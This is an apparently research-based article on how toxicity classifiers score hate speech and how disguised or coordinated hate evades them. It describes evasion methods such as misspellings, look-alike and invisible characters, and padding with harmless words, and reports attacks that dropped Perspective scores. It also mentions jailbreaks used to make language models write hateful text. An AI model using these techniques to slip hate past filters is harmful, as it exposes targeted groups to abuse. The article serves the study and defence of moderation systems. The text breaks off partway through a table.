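# Whether toxicity classifiers detect coordinated hate campaigns and disguised hateful text

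## How toxicity detectors work and what it means to evade them

A toxicity classifier, or detector, is a program that gives a text a score or label for abusive or hateful content. Websites use detectors to moderate comments. AI developers use them to remove abusive text from training data and to measure how often a language model produces it. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so they usually use a detector to select which posts a person reviews, and often no person reviews the posts at all.

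Anyone who wants hateful messages to reach a target therefore has a reason to evade the detector. They can disguise the wording, or send so many messages from different accounts that losing some hardly matters. A system can be good at recognising individual hateful messages and still fail completely to recognise that many messages form one campaign.

### From comment to decision

A detector that receives the comment "Varnians ruin every town they move to" (both the comment and the nationality are invented) first splits it into tokens, the units a language model processes. Many models have a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. "Town" will probably be a single token, while "Varnians", which is not in any vocabulary, breaks into several fragments. Misspelled words break up in the same way, so if the writer types "ru1n", the model receives fragments that seldom occurred in the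 hateful texts it learned from.

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, set out to remove this weakness from Perspective, a widely used public detector that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw runs. Their model has no vocabulary. It reads the bytes that encode each character and, at every position, forms candidate blocks of one to four bytes. A small scoring network weights the candidates, and the model passes on their weighted sum. In effect, the model learns its own word fragments during training, so an odd character can no longer stop a word from matching a vocabulary entry. The odd character still changes the input, though, and can change the score.

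A neural network then processes the whole sequence together, which lets it treat "ruin" beside a nationality differently from "ruin" beside "dinner". It outputs a number between 0 and 1, or several numbers for different kinds of abuse. Suppose the comment about Varnians gets 0.74. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, that such a score from Perspective does not mean a 74% chance of hate or measure how bad the comment is. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, a balance not found in real comment sections.

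The score has no effect until someone compares it with a threshold. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for newspaper comment sections, by default rejects comments that score above 0.8. Researchers have often counted a text as toxic if it scores 0.7 or higher. The Varnian comment would therefore appear on the newspaper's page but count as toxic in a study that used the 0.7 threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also more harmless text, so setting it is as much a policy choice as a technical one. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence" before removing content (quoted in Kayyali 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Other things being equal, that change means Meta wrongly removes less content but leaves more violations up.

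Sites also differ in what they do with posts that score above the threshold. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Under the rule of thumb in Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post when its prediction is nearly certain and otherwise queues it for human review. A small blog may delete everything above its threshold, though Jigsaw advised against this. Most published tests measure only the score, so they show whether a text would pass the detector but not necessarily whether it would stay on a platform.

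### Four families of detector

The oldest kind of detector is the blocklist, a list of banned words that a program compares with each post. It takes little computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But it misses the comment about Varnians, because every word in it is ordinary, and it blocks a post that quotes a banned word to condemn it. Platforms still use blocklists alongside learned models, as Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *HateDay*.

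Fine-tuned encoder models came next. An encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns a text into numbers that reflect its words in context. Developers fine-tune it by continuing its training on thousands of texts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Many of these detectors are free to download. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found 62 English-language hate speech detectors on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Seven of them accounted for 97% of the downloads.

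In this kind of training, the model learns a rule from whatever the texts labelled hateful have in common, rather than being given a written one, and the rule it learns can be wrong. If most training texts that mention a group are attacks on it, the group's name alone can raise the score. In early evaluations, Jigsaw found that its own model rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic for this reason.

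Commercial services, the third family, often run similar models on the provider's computers. The customer sends a text and gets scores back. Unlike the other families, these services offer only black-box access, meaning that outsiders see the outputs but cannot inspect the parameters or the training data. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, free of charge. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns that rules built on particular scores may need recalibration because the company keeps upgrading the model. The same text may therefore fail today and pass next year. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

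An LLM moderator is a large language model instructed or trained to decide whether a text breaks a policy. *Digital Guardians* (2025), for instance, gave GPT-4 a written list of what counts as hate speech and had it answer yes or no for reader comments from German newspapers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models built for this job. Each takes a policy and a text and returns a decision with its reasoning. A site can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

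That flexibility takes more time and computing power. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate. For some subjects, such as self-harm, the company runs small, fast classifiers first and has the slower model review only the text they flag. In such a setup, the slower model never reviews text that the first classifiers miss.

A written policy does not settle every case either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had several models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The models usually agreed with each other, and making the instructions more or less detailed left 95–96% of each model's decisions unchanged. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules from the same policy.

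The balance between these families is shifting because Perspective is closing. Jigsaw opened it to the public in 2017, after a collaboration with Wikimedia, to help websites moderate comments. It was free and eventually covered 18 languages, and by 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day for customers including the *New York Times*. Jigsaw's engineering manager, Lucy Vasserman, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later also used it to test their language models and reduce harmful training data.

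Jigsaw will end its Perspective API service on 31 December 2026, so researchers will lose the tool they used to produce a decade of published toxicity scores. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers customers no help with migration.

No single system is replacing Perspective. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, advise customers to switch from its Perspective plugin to one that uses general-purpose language models. Sites that want a ready-made service can use OpenAI's endpoint, and those that want to run their own model can use Detoxify, an encoder trained on data that Jigsaw published, or "guard" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models that take the policy as part of their input. The largest platforms build their own systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement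 with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI systems, each of which must outperform existing methods in tests before it replaces them, while people still make the highest-stakes decisions. Much of the published evidence on evasion concerns Perspective and encoder models, so it applies less well to the newer systems.

### Toxicity and hate speech

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for an identity such as race, religion, gender or disability. The two overlap a good deal, but a comment such as "This recipe is garbage and so are you" is toxic without being hateful. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) added curses to sentences with no hate in them, and Perspective rated the results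 as very likely toxic. Hate speech can also contain no rude words, as in the comment about Varnians.

People who study hate speech do not agree on its limits. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) reports large variation between datasets and proposes that the defining feature is hostility related to the target's membership of a group. That leaves open which groups count. OpenAI lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste, and classes hatred of any other group, such as chess players, as harassment. Tonneau and colleagues also count political groups. Their examples of hateful posts include "Greens are vermin", which would be harassment under OpenAI's definitions. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate in their German sample, so anyone who scored OpenAI's hate category against their labels would record many misses caused by the difference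 in definitions.

Definitions can also vary within a single product. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review, the instructions for its training-data labellers required only one of the two.

To compare five commercial services, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) chose the categories from each service that best matched each dataset's labels, then used the highest score among them. The results therefore depend on the auditors' matching as well as on the services. The audit also found that the scores often separated hateful from harmless text better than the final yes-or-no labels did, which suggests that badly placed thresholds caused some of the errors.

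### Counting the errors

Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts, 100 of which are hateful. Its detector flags 80% of the hateful posts and mistakenly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All posts | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, here 80%. A false positive is a harmless post that it flags, and there are 495 of them. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. A moderator would therefore read about seven flagged posts for every hateful one. Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is almost 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

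The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Here it is 0.24 for the hateful posts and 0.97 for the harmless ones. Many studies report macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is about 0.61 here.

On a test set with 5,000 hateful and 5,000 harmless posts, the same detector has the same recall and false-positive rate, but its precision rises to 94% and its macro F1 to 0.87. The scores rise because the test contains far fewer harmless posts for each hateful one. Researchers like balanced test sets because rare hate is expensive to collect, and Hartmann and colleagues' audit used them throughout. Precision figures from such tests don't show how precise a detector would be on a live platform.

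Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets, randomly sampled from a single day in September 2022, and found that on average 0.7% were hateful. Offensive posts that attacked no group were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language or country, and these are the posts that a detector most easily mistakes for hate. The best available model did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any of the eight languages or four countries. If moderators read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20–40% of the hate in most of the samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English was 5.1 million a day.

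Evasion means changing a hateful text so that a detector labels it harmless while people still understand it. Tests of evasion also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of altered hateful texts that the detector labels harmless. Suppose users reword all 80 flagged posts and 60 now pass. The attack success rate is 75%, and recall on the site's 100 hateful posts has dropped from 80% to 20%.

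The success rate depends on the starting texts. Shen and colleagues attacked 120 texts that all three of their target detectors had flagged, so their rates leave out hateful text that would have passed unaltered. The rate also doesn't measure whether the meaning survived. Changing "ruin" to "visit" gets the comment about Varnians through but removes the insult, so a high success rate is evidence of evasion only if the study also checks that readers still get the message.

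### One message or a campaign

In a coordinated hate campaign, or raid, people or accounts act together to send many hateful messages against a person or group. Suppose they send 500 replies to a Varnian journalist in one day. At 20% recall, the level after the rewording above, the detector flags 100 and misses 400. At 80% recall it does far better, but 100 attacks still reach the journalist.

Those figures assume that the campaign's messages vary as much as ordinary hateful posts do, but often they may not. Near-copies of one text get nearly the same score, so the detector will tend to flag almost all of them or almost none. Platforms can also detect the repetition itself. Meta, for example, describes technology that acts on a new post if it matches, or nearly matches, one already found to break the rules. This method requires a person or system to recognise a first post, and it works less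 well as the wording of the messages diverges.

This kind of matching still works on content. A campaign is defined by its senders, targets and timing, and the usual detector receives none of that information. Perspective scored each text in isolation, so the five-hundredth copy of a message got the same score as the first. Higher recall would not enable a detector of this design to recognise a raid. To recognise one, a platform has to look at how groups of accounts behave. Cyberbullying research faces the same limit. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) distinguishes cyberbullying from hate speech partly because the bully acts repeatedly over time, which no single message can reveal.

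Getting each message past a detector is different from avoiding recognition as a group, and a campaign can do either without the other. If 500 accounts each ask the journalist "Isn't it time you went home?", every message may pass undisguised, and the hostility lies mostly in the number of messages. If the messages are crude, the detector may remove every one, but if nothing connects the accounts, their owners can try again. Shen and colleagues write about hate campaigns driven by language models, but their experiments measure whether individual machine-written messages get past a detector, not whether a platform would notice that the messages belonged together.

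## How well detectors recognise plain, implied and coded hate

Shen and colleagues measured how eight detectors handled undisguised hateful text before attacking any of them. They prompted six language models to write hostile, neutral and positive statements about 34 identity groups. Each model answered in its normal state and after "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Two researchers labelled each of the 11,016 answers, and a third settled disagreements. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. Jailbroken models wrote about nine in ten of the hateful texts, so the collection leans towards open hostility.

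Most of the detectors did well on it. TweetHate, a free encoder model fine-tuned on tweets, had the highest macro F1 score, 0.864. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored 0.852 and Perspective 0.821. TweetHate and OpenAI's endpoint had similar scores but made different errors. TweetHate missed 19% of the hateful texts, while OpenAI's endpoint missed 10%. Of the texts TweetHate flagged, 11% were harmless, compared with 19% for OpenAI's endpoint.

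Scores also depended on which model had written the text. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and OpenAI's fell from 0.905 to 0.658. Perspective's drop came from false positives. It wrongly flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts. GPT-4 often swore for emphasis, and 53% of its harmless texts contained profanity, against 17% for GPT-3.5. Given the F1 score and the number of texts in each class, Perspective must still have caught nearly all the hateful texts, so switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would not have got more plain hate past it. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on newer language models, which is broader than their Perspective figures support, and they partly blame GPT-4's less readable and more varied prose.

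All six models that generated the texts date from 2022 or 2023, which is old for this field. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study with OpenAI's newer moderation model and three more recent text generators. The newer moderation model scored 0.838 on the original texts, the same as its predecessor in their rerun. The old prompts and jailbreaks produced no hateful text from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss, or from the version of GPT-4 then available. Mistral-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, produced hateful text in 1,253 of 1,836 attempts. Detection is therefore still needed despite the safeguards in the leading models, because people can choose a model with weaker ones.

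The detectors did worse on human writing than on machine-written text. On posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, Shen and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.742 for TweetHate, 0.679 for Perspective and 0.632 for OpenAI's endpoint. They found that the human posts varied more than the machine-written texts. When Becker and colleagues reran the test, TweetHate scored 0.663 on human posts, OpenAI's newer model 0.520 and Perspective 0.484. The two teams used different thresholds, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. Both found that detectors did worse on human posts, so a good score on machine-written hate is a poor guide to how a detector will do on a comment page.

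### Commercial services on implied hate

Implied hate expresses hate through stereotype, insinuation or code, without slurs or profanity. "Varnians ruin every town they move to" is a fairly blunt example. "Funny how the bicycles vanish whenever Varnians move in" is subtler because it leaves the reader to infer the accusation of theft.

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services using collections of texts that differ in how openly they express hate. Civil Comments contains long comments from news sites, and its hate is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains social media posts that annotators marked for the stereotypes they imply. ToxiGen contains statements by the language model GPT-3 about minority groups, mostly without slurs. The table gives the share of hateful texts each service missed, then the share of harmless texts it flagged.

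| Service | Civil Comments | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 53% / 9% | 33% or 54% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28% / 20% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% / 58% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |

OpenAI has two miss rates for ToxiGen because the audit's published results are inconsistent. The audit lists a miss rate of 33%, but it also lists 70% accuracy on the same test, which implies a miss rate of about 54% because half the texts were hateful.

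Every service missed a larger share of the hate in ToxiGen than in Civil Comments. Perspective, for example, missed 21% in Civil Comments and 75% in ToxiGen. Google's service missed the smallest share in Civil Comments, but it flagged so many harmless comments there that a site could hardly have used it to delete comments automatically.

Perspective could recognise more hate than its 75% miss rate suggests. Given a random pair of one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen statement, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. Many implied insults scored above harmless text but below the threshold for flagging.

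Some of the apparent misses may also be errors in the labels. Two of the researchers reread a sample of 1,086 texts labelled hateful that the services had missed, drawn from ToxiGen and from HateXplain, a collection of short, mostly explicit posts. Depending on the service, they judged 7–12% not hateful and were unsure about another 12–18%. The two agreed only moderately, so no detector could match everyone's judgement of such texts.

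The audit ran from March to August 2024, so its figures apply to the services as they were then. OpenAI has since replaced the model the audit tested.

### Twitch's AutoMod

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a moderation filter, on Twitch itself. Twitch is a live-streaming platform where viewers write in a public chat beside the video. AutoMod uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages, and each streamer chooses how strict it should be.

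The researchers opened channels that nobody else could see and used one automated account to post over 107,000 comments from four collections. A second account recorded which messages appeared in the chat, and a third received those AutoMod held back, with the reason for each. They ran the main test between December 2024 and January 2025 with all discrimination filters at their strictest level.

AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. Its results on the four collections varied widely:

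| Collection | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

The SBIC figure is striking because the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. AutoMod had its highest recall on DynaHate, a dataset people wrote to fool a hate speech detector. But it blocked the same share of DynaHate's harmless messages, so its decisions there were no better than chance. The Implicit Hate Corpus consists of tweets from hate communities and their followers.

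Difficulty alone does not explain AutoMod's 7% on ToxiGen. The researchers selected only hateful statements that an existing classifier had scored at 0.8 or higher, so a program could recognise the ones AutoMod missed. This makes it less likely that those statements were too vague for any detector, but it also means that no person had confirmed each label.

Stricter settings would not have solved the problem for streamers, because recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus rose only from 5.3% at the mildest active level to 6.4% at the strictest.

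Shukla and colleagues then gave Twitch's written guidelines to seven language models, ranging from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, and asked them to judge 10,000 of the same messages, half of them hateful. The models had better recall and F1 scores than AutoMod without task-specific training. The comparison favours the models more than live use would, because AutoMod has to decide during a live chat and the models may have seen some of the messages in training, as the collections had been public for years. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute AutoMod's lower recall to the messages alone.

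### Slurs, swearing and identity words

About 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained no swear words. To test whether the lack of slurs was the cause, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The new versions are more offensive, so AutoMod was right to block them, but the stereotype or insult in the rest of each post had not been enough to trigger a block without the slur.

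The same reliance on words causes false positives. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense when the intent is clear. The researchers had GPT-4o write supportive, educational or neutral sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. It would block a much smaller share of ordinary harmless chat, because every sentence in this test contained a phrase chosen for its sensitivity. But for a streamer whose viewers discuss such subjects, it would block much of the conversation. AutoMod also evaluated each message in isolation, and simple misspellings of sensitive terms often got past it.

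Tweets that are offensive but not hateful cause a similar problem, because they far outnumber hateful ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of tweets in several languages, tested freely available models and Perspective and kept the best for each language. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were offensive but did not attack a protected group.

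Identity words can mislead detectors in the same way, as Jigsaw found with "I am a gay man". Shen and colleagues measured each word's influence by replacing it with a blank and checking how much the score changed. "Gay" had the largest influence on Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and TweetHate. Words such as "inferior" and "weak" also ranked highly, which is more reasonable because they often express the insult.

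A detector has to recognise whom a message attacks, so an identity word's large influence on the score is not necessarily an error. In a cleaner test, Hartmann and colleagues compared scores for the same sentence with two different identity words, one for a marginalised group and one for the corresponding majority. Terms for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average, while broader labels such as "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already pushed the score up. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

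A difference of 0.24 can easily push a harmless sentence over a threshold. In the 2026 rerun of HateBench, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". Becker and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when they used the original study's thresholds. The word "gay" had probably raised the scores either way, but only the newer thresholds turned the higher scores into false positives.

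Words with pleasant associations can have the opposite effect. In the commercial audit, "lucky", "health" and "brave" were among the words that pushed hateful statements towards a harmless label. More elaborate systems can still make this mistake. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) presents a framework that corrects a language model's reasoning about implied hate. One of the failures it documents involves a comment alluding to the persecution of a minority, which the framework misread as a description of a harmless scene because it contained the words "enjoy" and "facilities".

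### Differences between target groups

A detector that relies on identity words can make both kinds of error about the same group. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services tended to miss implied hate against LGBTQIA+ people, especially when it named no group, and to flag harmless text that did name them. An insult to a gay user could therefore stay up while the user's reply is removed.

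The size of these differences depends on the service. In a ToxiGen sample of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. It therefore missed at most 15 hateful statements but wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless ones, which made its decisions almost useless. Most of the services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's was more likely than the others to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

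Perspective's scores for different target groups depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. On machine-written text, its F1 in the HateBench study ranged from 0.667 for gay people to 0.933 for Christians. On human posts, it ranged from 0.619 for migrant workers to 0.847 for bisexual people. Perspective did better on human posts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people than on those about straight people, but the order reversed on machine-written text.

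The contrast is even sharper for AutoMod's filter for hate against disabled people, which caught 44% of the relevant messages in DynaHate and 3% in ToxiGen. Testing on DynaHate alone would therefore suggest that Twitch protects disabled users much better than testing on ToxiGen alone would. False positives on the word "gay" recur across detectors and studies, but most other rankings of groups could change if the detectors were tested on another collection.

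### Hate presented as fact or argument

Much implied hate is phrased as a factual claim. "Varnians commit two thirds of the burglaries in this town" contains no insult and might appear in a news report. Whether it is hateful depends partly on whether it is true, why the writer mentions it and what the writer wants readers to conclude. A detector that receives only the sentence lacks this information.

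In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) studied hateful arguments on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They used 227 hateful messages, each containing at least one premise and a conclusion, and 294 non-hateful messages from the same forum. Annotators marked check-worthy claims, meaning factual claims of enough public interest that someone should verify them.

The hate category of OpenAI's endpoint separated the two groups fairly well at a low threshold. Macro F1 was 0.808 at a threshold of 0.1, but fell to 0.661 at 0.5 and to 0.398, worse than guessing, at 0.9. The harassment category did better at 0.5, with a macro F1 of 0.798. A site that used only the hate category at a threshold of 0.5 would have missed many messages that the same endpoint flagged as harassment.

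This endpoint gave hateful messages with a check-worthy claim an average hate score of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for those without one, so factual phrasing did not hide the hate from it. Ocampo and colleagues take this as a sign that messages with such claims are more hateful, but that assumes the score measures hatefulness accurately. The difference was also small, and the messages differed in other ways. A fairer test of whether factual phrasing conceals hate would compare scores for the same hostility expressed once as a claim and once as an opinion.

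Twelve downloadable language models also classified the messages. Their macro F1 scores ranged from 0.380 to 0.785, and larger models did not reliably score higher. Command-R, the largest model tested at 104 billion parameters according to the version names, scored lowest, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 reached 0.687.

When the three largest models were told which claims were check-worthy, using labels from combined human and machine annotation, their average score rose from 0.520 to 0.674. Medium-sized models got worse with labels, as did the smaller ones on average, and no large model with labels beat the best medium-sized model without them. A moderation system would also need a source of labels, and it could not yet rely on a language model alone, because the best one agreed with a human annotator on only about 59% of the claims.

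In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) come closer to the fairer test by keeping the hostile position fixed and changing how the text argues for it. They call the result soft hate speech, meaning text that sounds reasonable but leads readers towards blaming or excluding a group. Their method starts with a hostile conclusion, such as "Varnians should leave", and works backwards to a general value that most readers share and a specific claim that connects the value to the group. The finished text contains only the value and the claim, and readers supply the conclusion themselves. For instance, it might read "A town has a duty to keep its residents safe. Burglaries have doubled since the Varnians came."

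The benchmark has 4,745 such texts about 28 groups. Su and colleagues tested encoder models, general-purpose language models and models built for safety filtering. All three families did consistently worse on soft hate than on open hate. Detection improved significantly when the researchers gave the models the intermediate steps of the argument. This suggests that the models can often judge a hostile position once it is explicit, but have more trouble finding it in the text.

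Two features of the benchmark limit what the drop means for a platform. First, the method discarded any candidate text that failed a safety filter, so it selected for texts that filters pass. Second, the texts were designed to comply with typical moderation policies, so a model that lets one through may be applying its policy correctly. Removing such arguments would require a wider rule that would also affect sincere debate about crime or immigration, but under the existing rule a patient writer can promote the exclusion of a group without breaking it.

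Language models seem to have an advantage over older services on less demanding material. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which commercial language models reached 70–73% accuracy at detecting toxic content, significantly better than Perspective, and caught 73–86% of it. Llama 2, a downloadable model, reached only 63% accuracy. Those models are several generations old, and the newer results from Stormfront and SoftHateBench concern harder texts, so the figures don't form a trend. But they vary enough that it is unsafe to assume all LLM moderators perform equally well.

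### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is a word or phrase that seems innocent to most people but has a second meaning for a particular audience. Suppose a hostile forum starts calling Varnians "lamplighters". The sentence "Too many lamplighters on our street" contains no recognised insult or group name. Blocking the word would also block posts about street history, but allowing it would let the insult through. The writer can also deny intending the second meaning.

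*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) confirmed that hateful text containing dog whistles easily evades Perspective. It also points out that a coded phrase need not be hateful. "Wonder-working power", for example, quietly signals that a speaker is an evangelical Christian. A detector therefore has to recognise that a phrase is coded, work out its hidden meaning and decide whether that meaning attacks anyone.

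Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested the recognition and interpretation steps on 100 sentences from social media and the US Congress. Fifty contained a dog whistle, 25 used a potential dog whistle in its ordinary sense, and 25 contained no such word. Four language models had to detect any dog whistle, identify it and define it. The researchers gave the same sentences to 62 online workers, who chose terms and definitions from a list.

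| Task | Online workers, accuracy | Best language model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a dog whistle is present | 66.8% | 86.7% |
| Identify it | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 73.5% |

Google's Gemini, given a few examples, was the best model in each case. The models outperformed the workers, but the workers had no specialist knowledge and dog whistles are meant to go unnoticed by such people, so their score is a low standard. The drop from the first row to the last also shows that some correct answers were partly luck, because a model sometimes recognised that a sentence contained a dog whistle but picked out a different, merely provocative word. These were 2023 models, and newer ones may do better, but 100 sentences would be weak evidence of that.

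Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier. They gave a model the suspected term, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences that used it, and asked which sentences used it in the coded sense. They repeated the question several times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. GPT-4 did best. They used this method to search about 7 million passages that contained known terms, and collected 16,550 high-confidence examples of coded use.

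This works because someone had already compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles. A platform could use such a glossary with a language model to avoid having to choose between blocking a word everywhere and ignoring it. The approach can help with "lamplighters" only after somebody has recorded the new meaning, and by then the forum's users may have switched to another word.

Language models learn some coded language during training. For example, the framework in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* correctly connected the phrase "crime rate" in one comment with a familiar racist insinuation. HateGuard has a language model reason step by step about newly emerging kinds of hate. According to the summary in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, HateGuard adapted to new terms faster than earlier methods and reached F1 scores of 90–99% with GPT-4.

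Finding a code that nobody has yet documented is a different task, and researchers have studied it much less. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) counted only two earlier studies of dog whistle detection in English, each with a small test on unfamiliar terms. A single post gives a detector little evidence that "lamplighter" has acquired a second meaning, because that evidence comes from how a community uses the word across many posts.

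## Altered spelling, symbols and hidden characters

Altered spelling hides much less from readers than a dog whistle, which relies on a meaning that outsiders don't know. Almost anyone can read "Varnians are p4thetic", but a detector may miss the insult.

### How a small change weakens the signal

Suppose a detector gives "Varnians are pathetic" a score of 0.88 (all scores in this example are invented). The sentence would score about 0.20 without "pathetic", which appeared in thousands of insults in the training data.

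If the writer types "p4thetic", the detector has no such word in its vocabulary. An older whole-word model either drops the word or replaces it with a general marker for unknown words, so the insult is lost and the score falls to around 0.20. An encoder such as BERT receives the word as fragments, perhaps "p", "4", "the" and "tic". Each fragment is only weak evidence of an insult, so the score might fall to 0.45. It would fall less if the training data contained similar misspellings.

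A character-based model compares short runs of letters instead of whole words. "Pathetic" contains six runs of three letters: pat, ath, the, het, eti and tic. "P4thetic" still contains the last four, so its toxicity score might fall only to 0.75.

The published attacks use several kinds of change:

| Change | Mild example | Effect on the detector's input |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "pahtetic", "p4thetic" | The word breaks into unfamiliar fragments |
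| Spaces or punctuation | "pa thetic", "pa.thetic" | One word becomes several |
| Look-alike characters | A Greek alpha in place of the first "a" | The letter looks almost the same but has a different code |
| Invisible characters | "pathetic" with a zero-width character inside | The input contains a code that the screen does not show |
| Sound-alike spelling | "puhthettic" | Only the pronunciation still matches |
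| Emoji | A clown face in place of "pathetic" | A symbol replaces the word |
| Padding | "Varnians are pathetic garden music holiday" | Harmless words surround an intact insult |

Padding adds harmless words to a hateful text. Unlike the other methods, it exploits the way a detector combines evidence from the whole text, so the added words can pull the score down. *All You Need is "Love"* points out that these words need not make the text harmless to a reader, even though adding hateful words to an ordinary text does make it hateful.

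### The first attacks on Perspective

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered the rude words in nine sample comments from the launch website for Jigsaw's Perspective, using dots, spaces, doubled letters or swapped letters. The original comments had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Adding two dots lowered the score of "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" from 91% to 11%.

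The attack involved trying different changes until the score dropped, so its nine successes show that evasion was possible, but not how often a first attempt would work. Perspective handled random misspellings somewhat better. Tools such as DeepWordBug, which Shen and colleagues later used in HateBench, automate the search for changes that work.

Hosseini and colleagues also added "not" to the comments, but "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" still scored 84%. The score evidently depended almost entirely on a few rude words, which helps explain why disguising those words was so effective.

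A change that hid a word in one comment was also likely to hide it in others, so one participant in a raid can find a spelling that works and the rest can copy it. The experiment did not test whether a platform would notice hundreds of accounts using the same odd spelling.

Jigsaw repaired part of this weakness within about 18 months. *All You Need is "Love"* retested the nine altered comments in 2018, and they scored between 0.38 and 0.94, with six at 0.70 or higher. The comments had been public for over a year by then, so the retest can't show whether Perspective had become better at altered spelling in general or only at examples like these. A new combination of changes, deleting the spaces and adding the word "love", still brought all nine original comments below 0.40, a range Perspective then labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

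### Words, characters and padding

The main experiment in *All You Need is "Love"* applied six automatic attacks to seven research models. The table gives the range of F1 scores for the hateful class under five of them. The sixth, another form of padding, had similar or slightly stronger effects.

| Attack | Two character-based models | Five word-based models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
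| Two letters swapped | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
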